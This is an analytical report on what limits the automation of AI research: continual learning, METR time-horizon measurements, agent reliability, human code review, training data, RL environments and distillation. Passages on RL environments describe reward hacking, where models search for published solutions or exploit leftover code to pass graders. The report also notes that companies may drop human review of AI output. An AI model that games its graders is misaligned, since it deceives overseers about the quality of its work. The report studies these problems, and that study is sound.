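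Self-distillation did badly when facts changed. The experimenters used monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to test whether each method could teach the model what was new without disturbing the rest. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Reinforcement learning did better, improving results on the new facts by up to 6.2 percentage points with little damage to the old ones. But it lost accuracy on a third test, predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was mostly noise. No method did well on everything. These results all come from one small model, and larger ones may forget less.

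Other work tries to get the advantages of both. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) save an agent's attempts as it works and repeatedly train it on them in the background, while users keep talking to it through an ordinary chat interface. On the one adversarial task they report, updating the weights generalized better to later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in context. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (Chan) tests whether a model can update its weights more selectively if it first works out from context which task it faces.

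Composer, the programming model of the software company Cursor, may be the closest thing to continual learning in a commercial product. O'Neill said on the September panel that Cursor tests the model every five hours and releases the new version if it has improved. This is very fast retraining of a model that all customers share, and it does not give each customer a model that learns their particular job over time.

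### Is it a brake today?

The lack of continual learning slows AI research only slightly, if at all. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year using models with frozen weights, and by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Research at such a company produces a lot of code, logs and results, so notes and long contexts work unusually well there as substitutes for continual learning. Learning on the job would still help. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said on the September panel that models hold research back where their judgement is poor or they cannot check their own work, and practice might improve both.

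Difficulty learning on the job holds AI back more in work that depends on unwritten knowledge, such as one client's tastes or the habits of a particular office. In such work, it mostly delays the use of AI. It slows the growth of AI's abilities only indirectly, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. The delay therefore gives useful time to a government worried about unemployment, but much less to a safety researcher worried about automated AI research.

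Greenblatt notes that developers already have far more computing than a human lifetime requires, so a model that learned as much from each example as a person does, and used no more computing than the brain, could soon be vastly superhuman. The lack of this ability is holding progress back a great deal. But Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated first, through more data, more computing and various tricks. If so, its absence will not delay the automation of AI research, the capability that most worries people who want more time.

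### Gradually or at a stroke

Most of those involved expect continual learning to arrive in stages. Kokotajlo imagines developers updating their models monthly, then weekly, then daily, until a more elegant method replaces these updates. Patel compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. On this view, the bottleneck eases gradually, and rivals copy each partial success.

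Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought learning on the job could look insurmountable until someone found a "magic trick", as happened with reasoning models. Those appeared two years after GPT-4, but Mowshowitz reckons that it took only about four months to get from knowing the idea worked to having a finished system. A new method would also have unused material to work with. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes that models already have enormous knowledge in their weights and hundreds of pages in their contexts, with no path from one to the other. Companies also hold records of many past sessions, which a new method could use immediately. Gradual improvement still seems more likely because the methods fail in such different ways, but a jump within a few months would not be surprising.

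Forecasts from AI labs have been somewhat too early. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Patel still described it as missing.

### Pooling what every copy learns

People cannot merge what they each learn from experience. If a developer could merge what all copies of a model learn, one model would in effect be learning every job in the economy. The June 2025 essay suggested that such a model might quickly become a superintelligence without further algorithmic progress.

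AI copies that share what they learn could gain experience much faster than one person. At 250 working days a year, a worker would wait about 4,000 years to meet a situation that comes up once in a million working days. With a million copies at work, there is a 63 percent chance on any given day that at least one meets it, and afterwards all of them could know how to handle it. Large numbers of copies can also make up for slow learning. If AI needs a thousand times as much experience as a person to master a skill, as the reply under the December essay supposes, twenty thousand copies sharing what they learn would still master it twenty times as fast as one person.

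But a lesson that applies on only one day in a million barely improves average performance unless mistakes on that day are very serious, and the copies learn the common lessons early. By December, Patel had come to a similar view, that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand would each learn less. He suspected a power law, in which each further gain requires multiplying the number of copies. If errors were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration, halving them would take about a thousand times as many copies.

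Merging is also hard. Lessons from two jobs can push the same parameters in opposite directions, which is catastrophic forgetting again, and Patel accepts that combining separately updated weights may be harder than updating one set. Written notes are easier to share. When Tablan and colleagues let each model read the other's notes, Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Claude's by just under 7. Customers would also have to agree to the sharing, and running more copies doesn't speed up experience that depends on rare events, such as wars.

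Pooling could make a model competent at a very wide range of existing jobs, perhaps within months of someone finding a method that works. Pooling alone is much less likely to produce superintelligence, since people correcting a model's work can mostly teach it only what they already know. To go beyond them, the model would need to learn from results, which for many jobs are slow to arrive or ambiguous.

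Pooling might still speed up the race, because the company with the best model would attract the most work, and that work would improve the model further. Patel expects this to push companies to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, and under continual learning that delay would mean four months of lost experience. Outsiders would probably notice the shift to continual learning. Models would get better at a particular workplace's tasks without a new version from the developer, and customers would become reluctant to switch suppliers because a new supplier's model would have to learn the job from scratch.

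## Long tasks and reliability

A model that learns nothing on the job can still finish unfamiliar work if the instructions contain everything it needs. Its limit is how much work it can do before something goes wrong. In 2023, the best models could do a few minutes' worth of programming. By late 2026, they could do about a week's worth on METR's test tasks, but OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's own researchers gave them.

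### How METR measures a time horizon

Until May 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that about four people usually attempt each task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

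Then the model gets the same instructions and some software tools, and attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program without doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, and METR calculates an 80% horizon in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. That ratio implies a β of about 0.6, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

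The name "time horizon" misleads people because a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

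METR also compares models with professionals who are new to the project. Their only knowledge of it comes from the instructions, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code, and a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot replace a day of that employee's work. The comparison leaves out almost all continual learning and most of the complications of ordinary jobs, such as vague goals and working with other people. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

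### From four minutes to sixteen hours

When METR published the method in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 it was 89. Part of the change came from the choice of tasks, because the new set lowered the scores of old models and raised those of recent ones.

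| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | |

These results came sooner than forecasters expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says she predicted in January that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours in February, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December.

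The intervals in the table widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Its set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model solves nearly everything, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent depends on a handful of tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

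The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and there is not enough public data to check this.

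Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will fall on the same line.

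### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced its task set, adding tasks far longer than any in the old set and open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling every 3.6 months.

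METR time horizons are doubling about every 110 days, a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, gave the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The rate had not slowed by November.

The results on judgement were much weaker. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test designs have improved somewhat, from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier to "borderline above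 the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects that to remain true. Epoch AI gave a similar caution about its own finding that AI progress has accelerated, because its measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

Adding longer tasks does not fully fix the measure. To time four people on a month-long task, METR would have to pay for four months of expert work, and some of the four would fail. So most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Cotra raises the deeper problem that very long tasks may not really exist. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can split a month of programming fairly well, and they nearly always have to split a project that takes years. She compares most big software projects to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred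 short tasks. If that were strictly true, agents that were reliable on 80-hour tasks could carry out projects of any size, with some managing and the rest doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

### When models reach a month

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167 ÷ 16), or 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 443 days, or between 14 and 15 months. At the older pace of 196 days, it would take nearly 22 months. Both periods start in May 2026, when METR published the 16-hour figure, not in December.

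The November result of a working week, or about 40 hours, provides a rough check on the doubling time. It came 196 days after the May result. In that time, the horizon would have grown from 16 hours to 45 if it doubled every 131 days, or to 32 if it doubled every 196 days. The November result fits the faster pace slightly better, though METR used different tasks the second time and 16 hours was a minimum. From 40 hours, 2.1 doublings remain.

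| Doubling time | Month reached, counting from 16 hours in May 2026 | Month reached, counting from 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 131 days | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| 196 days | March 2028 | December 2027 |

On tasks like METR's, models should succeed about half the time at a month's work by the summer of 2027, or by early 2028 if progress slows to its long-run rate. They may already do this on very tightly specified jobs. Cotra points to agents that wrote a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and agents that moved a large game to a new system, jobs that would each take one person weeks or months.

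### Do errors simply pile up?

Half the time is not good enough for most work, and it matters why the other half fails. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation. Suppose that in each minute of a task (human minutes, as in METR's measure) a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of getting through the whole task then halves with every additional stretch of length T, where T is its 50% horizon:

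p = 2^(−t ÷ T)

This is the law of radioactive decay, so the 50% horizon T determines the horizon at every other success rate. A model has an 80% chance of completing a task 3.1 times shorter than T, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8, and a 99% chance of completing one 69 times shorter. A model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. If Ord's model were right, reliability would be a serious bottleneck, since a model would need a horizon of more than a year of full-time work before anyone could trust it to complete a week-long task 99% of the time.

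Measured ratios are larger than 3.1. The ratio was about 5 in METR's first paper. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. In February 2026, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14. However, METR corrected an error in its analysis less than two weeks later, and the interval around that model's estimates is very wide.

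Agents' success rate falls more gently with task length than it would if they made fatal mistakes at a constant rate. At a constant rate, an agent would succeed on 6 percent of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 23 percent on METR's curve. But agents fail more short tasks than their horizons would suggest.

Repeated runs show that bad luck alone doesn't explain why AIs fail. If it did, an AI with a 50 percent chance of success on a task would get the same result in all six attempts only 3 percent of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Across METR's whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, while a statistical model based only on task length and chance predicted about 60 percent. So a given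 AI will usually either succeed at a task every time or fail every time, and long tasks are more likely to contain something it can't do.

Retrying therefore helps less than expected, because the second attempt tends to get stuck where the first did. But teaching the model the particular thing it lacks can turn a task that always fails into one that always succeeds. The developer does not have to reduce the error rate of every step to near zero, as Ord's model would require.

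Models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. That drop is bad news for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide it because they measure a model's best performance and not its worst. However, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and an agent working on code mostly doesn't have to read images.

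### What happens on real research work

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks from its own researchers without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Because success varies so much by type of work, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it.

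A 46 percent success rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on this work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. GPT-5, which METR first tested in August 2025, had a horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's January set. Performance on real research tasks at OpenAI was therefore about 14 months behind performance on the benchmark.

They may not be catching up slowly, though. If success rates on OpenAI's tasks fall with task length about as fast as on METR's, a rise from 23 to 46 percent corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the time horizon. Since that rise took seven months, the horizon would have doubled every four months, close to the pace on METR's tasks.

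Naam (2026), an author and investor, reads the same data far more pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied, so the gap is widening.

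The 80% figure matters because an agent that fails one time in five still needs someone watching it. The figure is also uncertain. Naam's comparison converts scores from a different index, because METR had not measured many of the models. He also answers the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If a tenth were, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short for reasons unrelated to task length. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably keep some that they expect an agent to fail, which makes the results look better. The 14-month lag is probably a fair central guess for success half the time. The lag is longer for work that nobody has to check, and nobody has measured it well.

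### Human review

Someone usually has to check the AI's work, which is a separate source of delay. If a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two to review, having AI do all the writing lets people produce at most five times as many changes, since each takes two hours of their time instead of ten. If only half of the AI's changes are good and the reviewer catches every bad one, each usable change takes four hours of review, and the gain is two and a half times. If 80 percent are good, the gain is four times. Better reliability therefore helps a great deal at first, but as long as a person reads every change, the gain can't exceed five times, however much the AI improves.

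Automated tests do not replace human code review. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment, published in March 2026, which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code from AI agents that had passed all the tests in a standard benchmark.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. So checking was not yet a hard limit there at twice the output, unless reviewers were letting through problems that nobody has noticed yet.

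The gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Reviewing code, deciding what to build and getting a team to agree also take time. The same pattern appears at Anthropic. Its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but in another of the METR notes, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are only somewhat more than twice as productive.

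Unlike the other limits, human review is one that a company could choose to drop. A company under pressure can let one model review another's work, or have people read only a sample of the changes, and output will jump that week. It may take months to see whether quality has suffered. The delay from human review is therefore the least secure of any here, and the people who would give up the review are also the ones who are supposed to notice when a model misbehaves.

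### How much delay remains

Agents' failures on long tasks slow AI research today. An agent that got 90 percent of half-day research tasks right would free many skilled people at OpenAI from supervising and redoing its work. But the effect is weak and getting weaker, and researchers can split up their work, give agents the pieces they handle well, and do the rest themselves. AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's summary of METR's assessment, though METR found that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

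If performance on real research tasks stays about 14 months behind performance on METR's, agents will complete month-long research tasks half the time by around the autumn of 2028. Laboratories could automate most of their research well before then, because they don't need any single agent to work alone for a month. A few agents that each work reliably for a day or two might be enough, if they keep good records and another agent divides up the work. On OpenAI's recent trend, agents will complete two-working-day tasks from its own set half the time in about ten months, and dependably perhaps a year after that. Task length alone is therefore more likely to delay automated research by one to two years than by five, and the delay would be shorter if AI helps speed up the research.

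Poor research judgement could remain a bottleneck even after AI can handle long tasks. Choosing a research direction or designing a test worth running may take a good researcher only an afternoon, so models can get better at long tasks without getting better at these. Models have gone from clearly bad to borderline at one such task in a year, which is too little evidence to predict either fast or slow progress. If judgement stalls while models take on longer tasks, AI will carry out enormous amounts of research that people still have to choose and assess.

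This bottleneck is easing in small steps and partly in public, so a sudden catch-up is less likely than it would be if the bottleneck were a missing learning method. The clearest sign that it was no longer holding AI back would be internal success rates like OpenAI's rising above 80 or 90 percent on day-long tasks that researchers hadn't chosen for being easy. A company no longer reading its agents' code would be a less reliable sign, since it could mean either that the agents had become dependable or that the company had gone ahead without knowing whether they were.

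## Training data and feedback

AI agents get better at long tasks largely through practice, which requires a supply of tasks and a way to score attempts. Developers can run short of human-written text for pretraining, tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning, or trustworthy feedback on work that no program can check. Most of the early worry was about running out of text.

### Human-written text

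Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text exists and when developers would have used it all. The 2024 version starts from an estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

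Much of the web isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, but each repeat helps less, so the researchers assumed that repetition could make a dataset worth at most five times its size. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets of the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years, which gives the paper's central date of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

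By 2025 Epoch AI thought human-written text might run out before 2030 but that other kinds of data could make up for it. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock of data tenfold or more, though it is unclear how much a model learns from a token of video compared with one of text. Developers already use such data on a large scale. Willison (2026) reports in *Kimi K2.5* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, continued pretraining its K2 model on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

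Models can also write training data, known as synthetic data. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A model can improve by training on the best of its own output. If it tries a hard problem a hundred times and a program picks out the two correct solutions, those two are better than its usual work. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens of attempts during its reasoning training, starting from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems.

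A shortage of text doesn't seem to have held developers back since. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that their 400 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 5e28 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 operations to train, a five-hundredth of that. By the usual rule of thumb, the data a run needs grows with the square root of its compute, so a run of 1e26 operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens. Developers often use several times more data than the rule suggests, to make a small model better, but even that is far less than 400 trillion tokens. Pretraining also appears to have sped up in 2026, when the shortage was expected to be close.

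### Tasks with checkable answers

A reinforcement learning environment is a setting where a model practices. It determines what the model can do, such as run code, click buttons or search documents, and what happens when it does. A task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe an environment that is a copy of Excel loaded with raw sales data. The model has to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

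The instruction, the starting files and the grader all have to agree. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs, uses a simple test for this. If R is the grader's score, E₀ the starting state and E* a state in which someone has completed the task, then

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

A grader fails this test if it rewards a model for doing nothing or rejects a correct solution. A grader that passes can still accept a shortcut that ignores the instruction, so UI-Mate adds an automated second stage that looks for faults in each grader and repairs them.

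Models are good at finding such shortcuts, a behaviour called reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution, or find the fix in a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Common training methods compare a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is only 6 percent. Once the model passes about 70 percent of the time, a laboratory might replace the task with a harder one, so the supply of suitable tasks keeps shrinking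 as models improve.

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. The environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. A faithful copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a shared licence.

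Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that buying cheap tasks can waste more money than it saves. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, one training run uses $480 of compute on that task, and five runs use $2,400. Mechanize has a commercial interest in expensive tasks, and a developer's own computing may well cost less than $15 per million tokens. But even at a fifth of that price, five runs on a bad $200 task would waste $480 of compute.

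The market for environments is growing quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. $1 billion would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the interviewer says one data supplier's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Yet these sums are small next to the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

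Money is therefore not the main limit on the supply of tasks. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them, checking their work, and making sure they haven't just had a language model do it are harder.

Variety matters as well as volume. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns that agents trained in a narrow set of environments often fail when the rules change. Automation may help with both variety and volume. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones covering four kinds of exercise. The synthetic problems led to better results on mathematics tests, and on programming tests when the model had ten tries. A reply under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a hypothetical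 large group of agents that notice which skills they lack, build environments to teach them and retrain. Those agents would need to build graders that other agents can't cheat.

### How much capability the compute buys

More tasks let a developer spend more compute on reinforcement learning, but how much that compute improves models is disputed. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) estimated the effect from OpenAI's published charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half as far, so the full climb from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more.

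Ord then considered how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute gives a similar gain. Reinforcement learning needs the square of that factor, so matching the jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Poor returns from reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it was a tiny part of training. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. In July 2025, xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before further gains required much more total compute.

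Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate rests on slopes read off a few points, and that better training methods can make those slopes much steeper. It relies partly on Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing methods. They found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C increases:

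R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half closely. Methods differed in their ceilings. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

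The curve applies to one model and one set of tasks. If B is 1, increasing compute from C_mid to ten times C_mid takes the model from 50 to 91 percent of its possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 points. After that, the developer needs new tasks, a better method or a better model. The curve also may not hold everywhere. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single law for the best use of compute in the game Craftax, and argues against expecting one for every environment.

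AI progress did not slow in the year after Ord's estimate, judging by METR's time horizons. But that doesn't refute the estimate, because pretraining improved, models used more compute for each answer, and developers applied reinforcement learning to many new kinds of work instead of pushing further on competition mathematics. If returns on any one kind of task fall as fast as Ord estimated, new kinds of tasks are even more valuable.

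### Work that no program can check

AI advanced first in mathematics and programming because a program can check the work within seconds, either by comparing an answer with the correct one or by running a set of tests. No such program exists for an essay or a research proposal. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer, and then scores new answers without further human input. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that models trained on open-ended writing without a reliable check tend to produce fluent text of low quality.

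*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes how the company tried to make automated feedback more reliable. To train a model to write research reports, StepFun had a language model mark each item on a checklist as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often disagreed with the experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three marks to pass or fail. For other open-ended work, it added a checker that reduces the reward when the judge picks the right answer for a bad reason.

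Feedback on work that a program can't check would matter less if skills learned on mathematics carried over to everything else. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small model on 5,000 requests each. Some copies were trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and others on open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring the responses.

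| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Checked mathematics | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Scored open-ended requests | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training alone produced 45 percent of the gain on one conversation test and 71 percent on the other. More of it might not help much, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored about the same. Open-ended training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. So skills spread between the two, but learning to write good answers takes feedback on the writing. These were small models giving single replies, and another language model judged the conversations. The same pattern is much less certain for research judgement in a frontier model.

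Long projects are even harder to train on, because an agent may take thousands of steps and get only one verdict at the end, with no indication of which steps were good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that training on such tasks tends to stall or collapse. Researchers are trying to identify the decisions that mattered, or to give the agent extra information during training. Ord estimates that even on ordinary tasks, reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

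Models can be trained in research judgement to some extent where there are records of how earlier research turned out. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains one model to tell, from titles and abstracts, which of two papers received more citations, then uses its scores as the reward for a second model that proposes ideas. Citations take years to arrive and partly measure fashion, so the second model may learn to propose what sounds popular. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses experimental results instead. Small models learned to predict which of two ideas would work better, and could also do so on a separately built dataset. AI companies presumably have far larger private records of experiments that worked or failed. Still, choosing between two written ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and METR found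 the best models only borderline at designing useful tests.

### Distillation

A company behind the frontier can avoid some of this work through distillation, training its model on a stronger model's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely.

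In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. The US agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

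An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren Millidge (2026) argues that training on another model's answers mostly gets a model started on a kind of problem, and that the large gains come later, when it trains on its own attempts. DeepSeek showed this with a version of R1 that learned to reason without starting examples, though less efficiently. Western companies pay human experts for similar examples, and Millidge thinks Chinese companies could do the same at home but find using models much cheaper.

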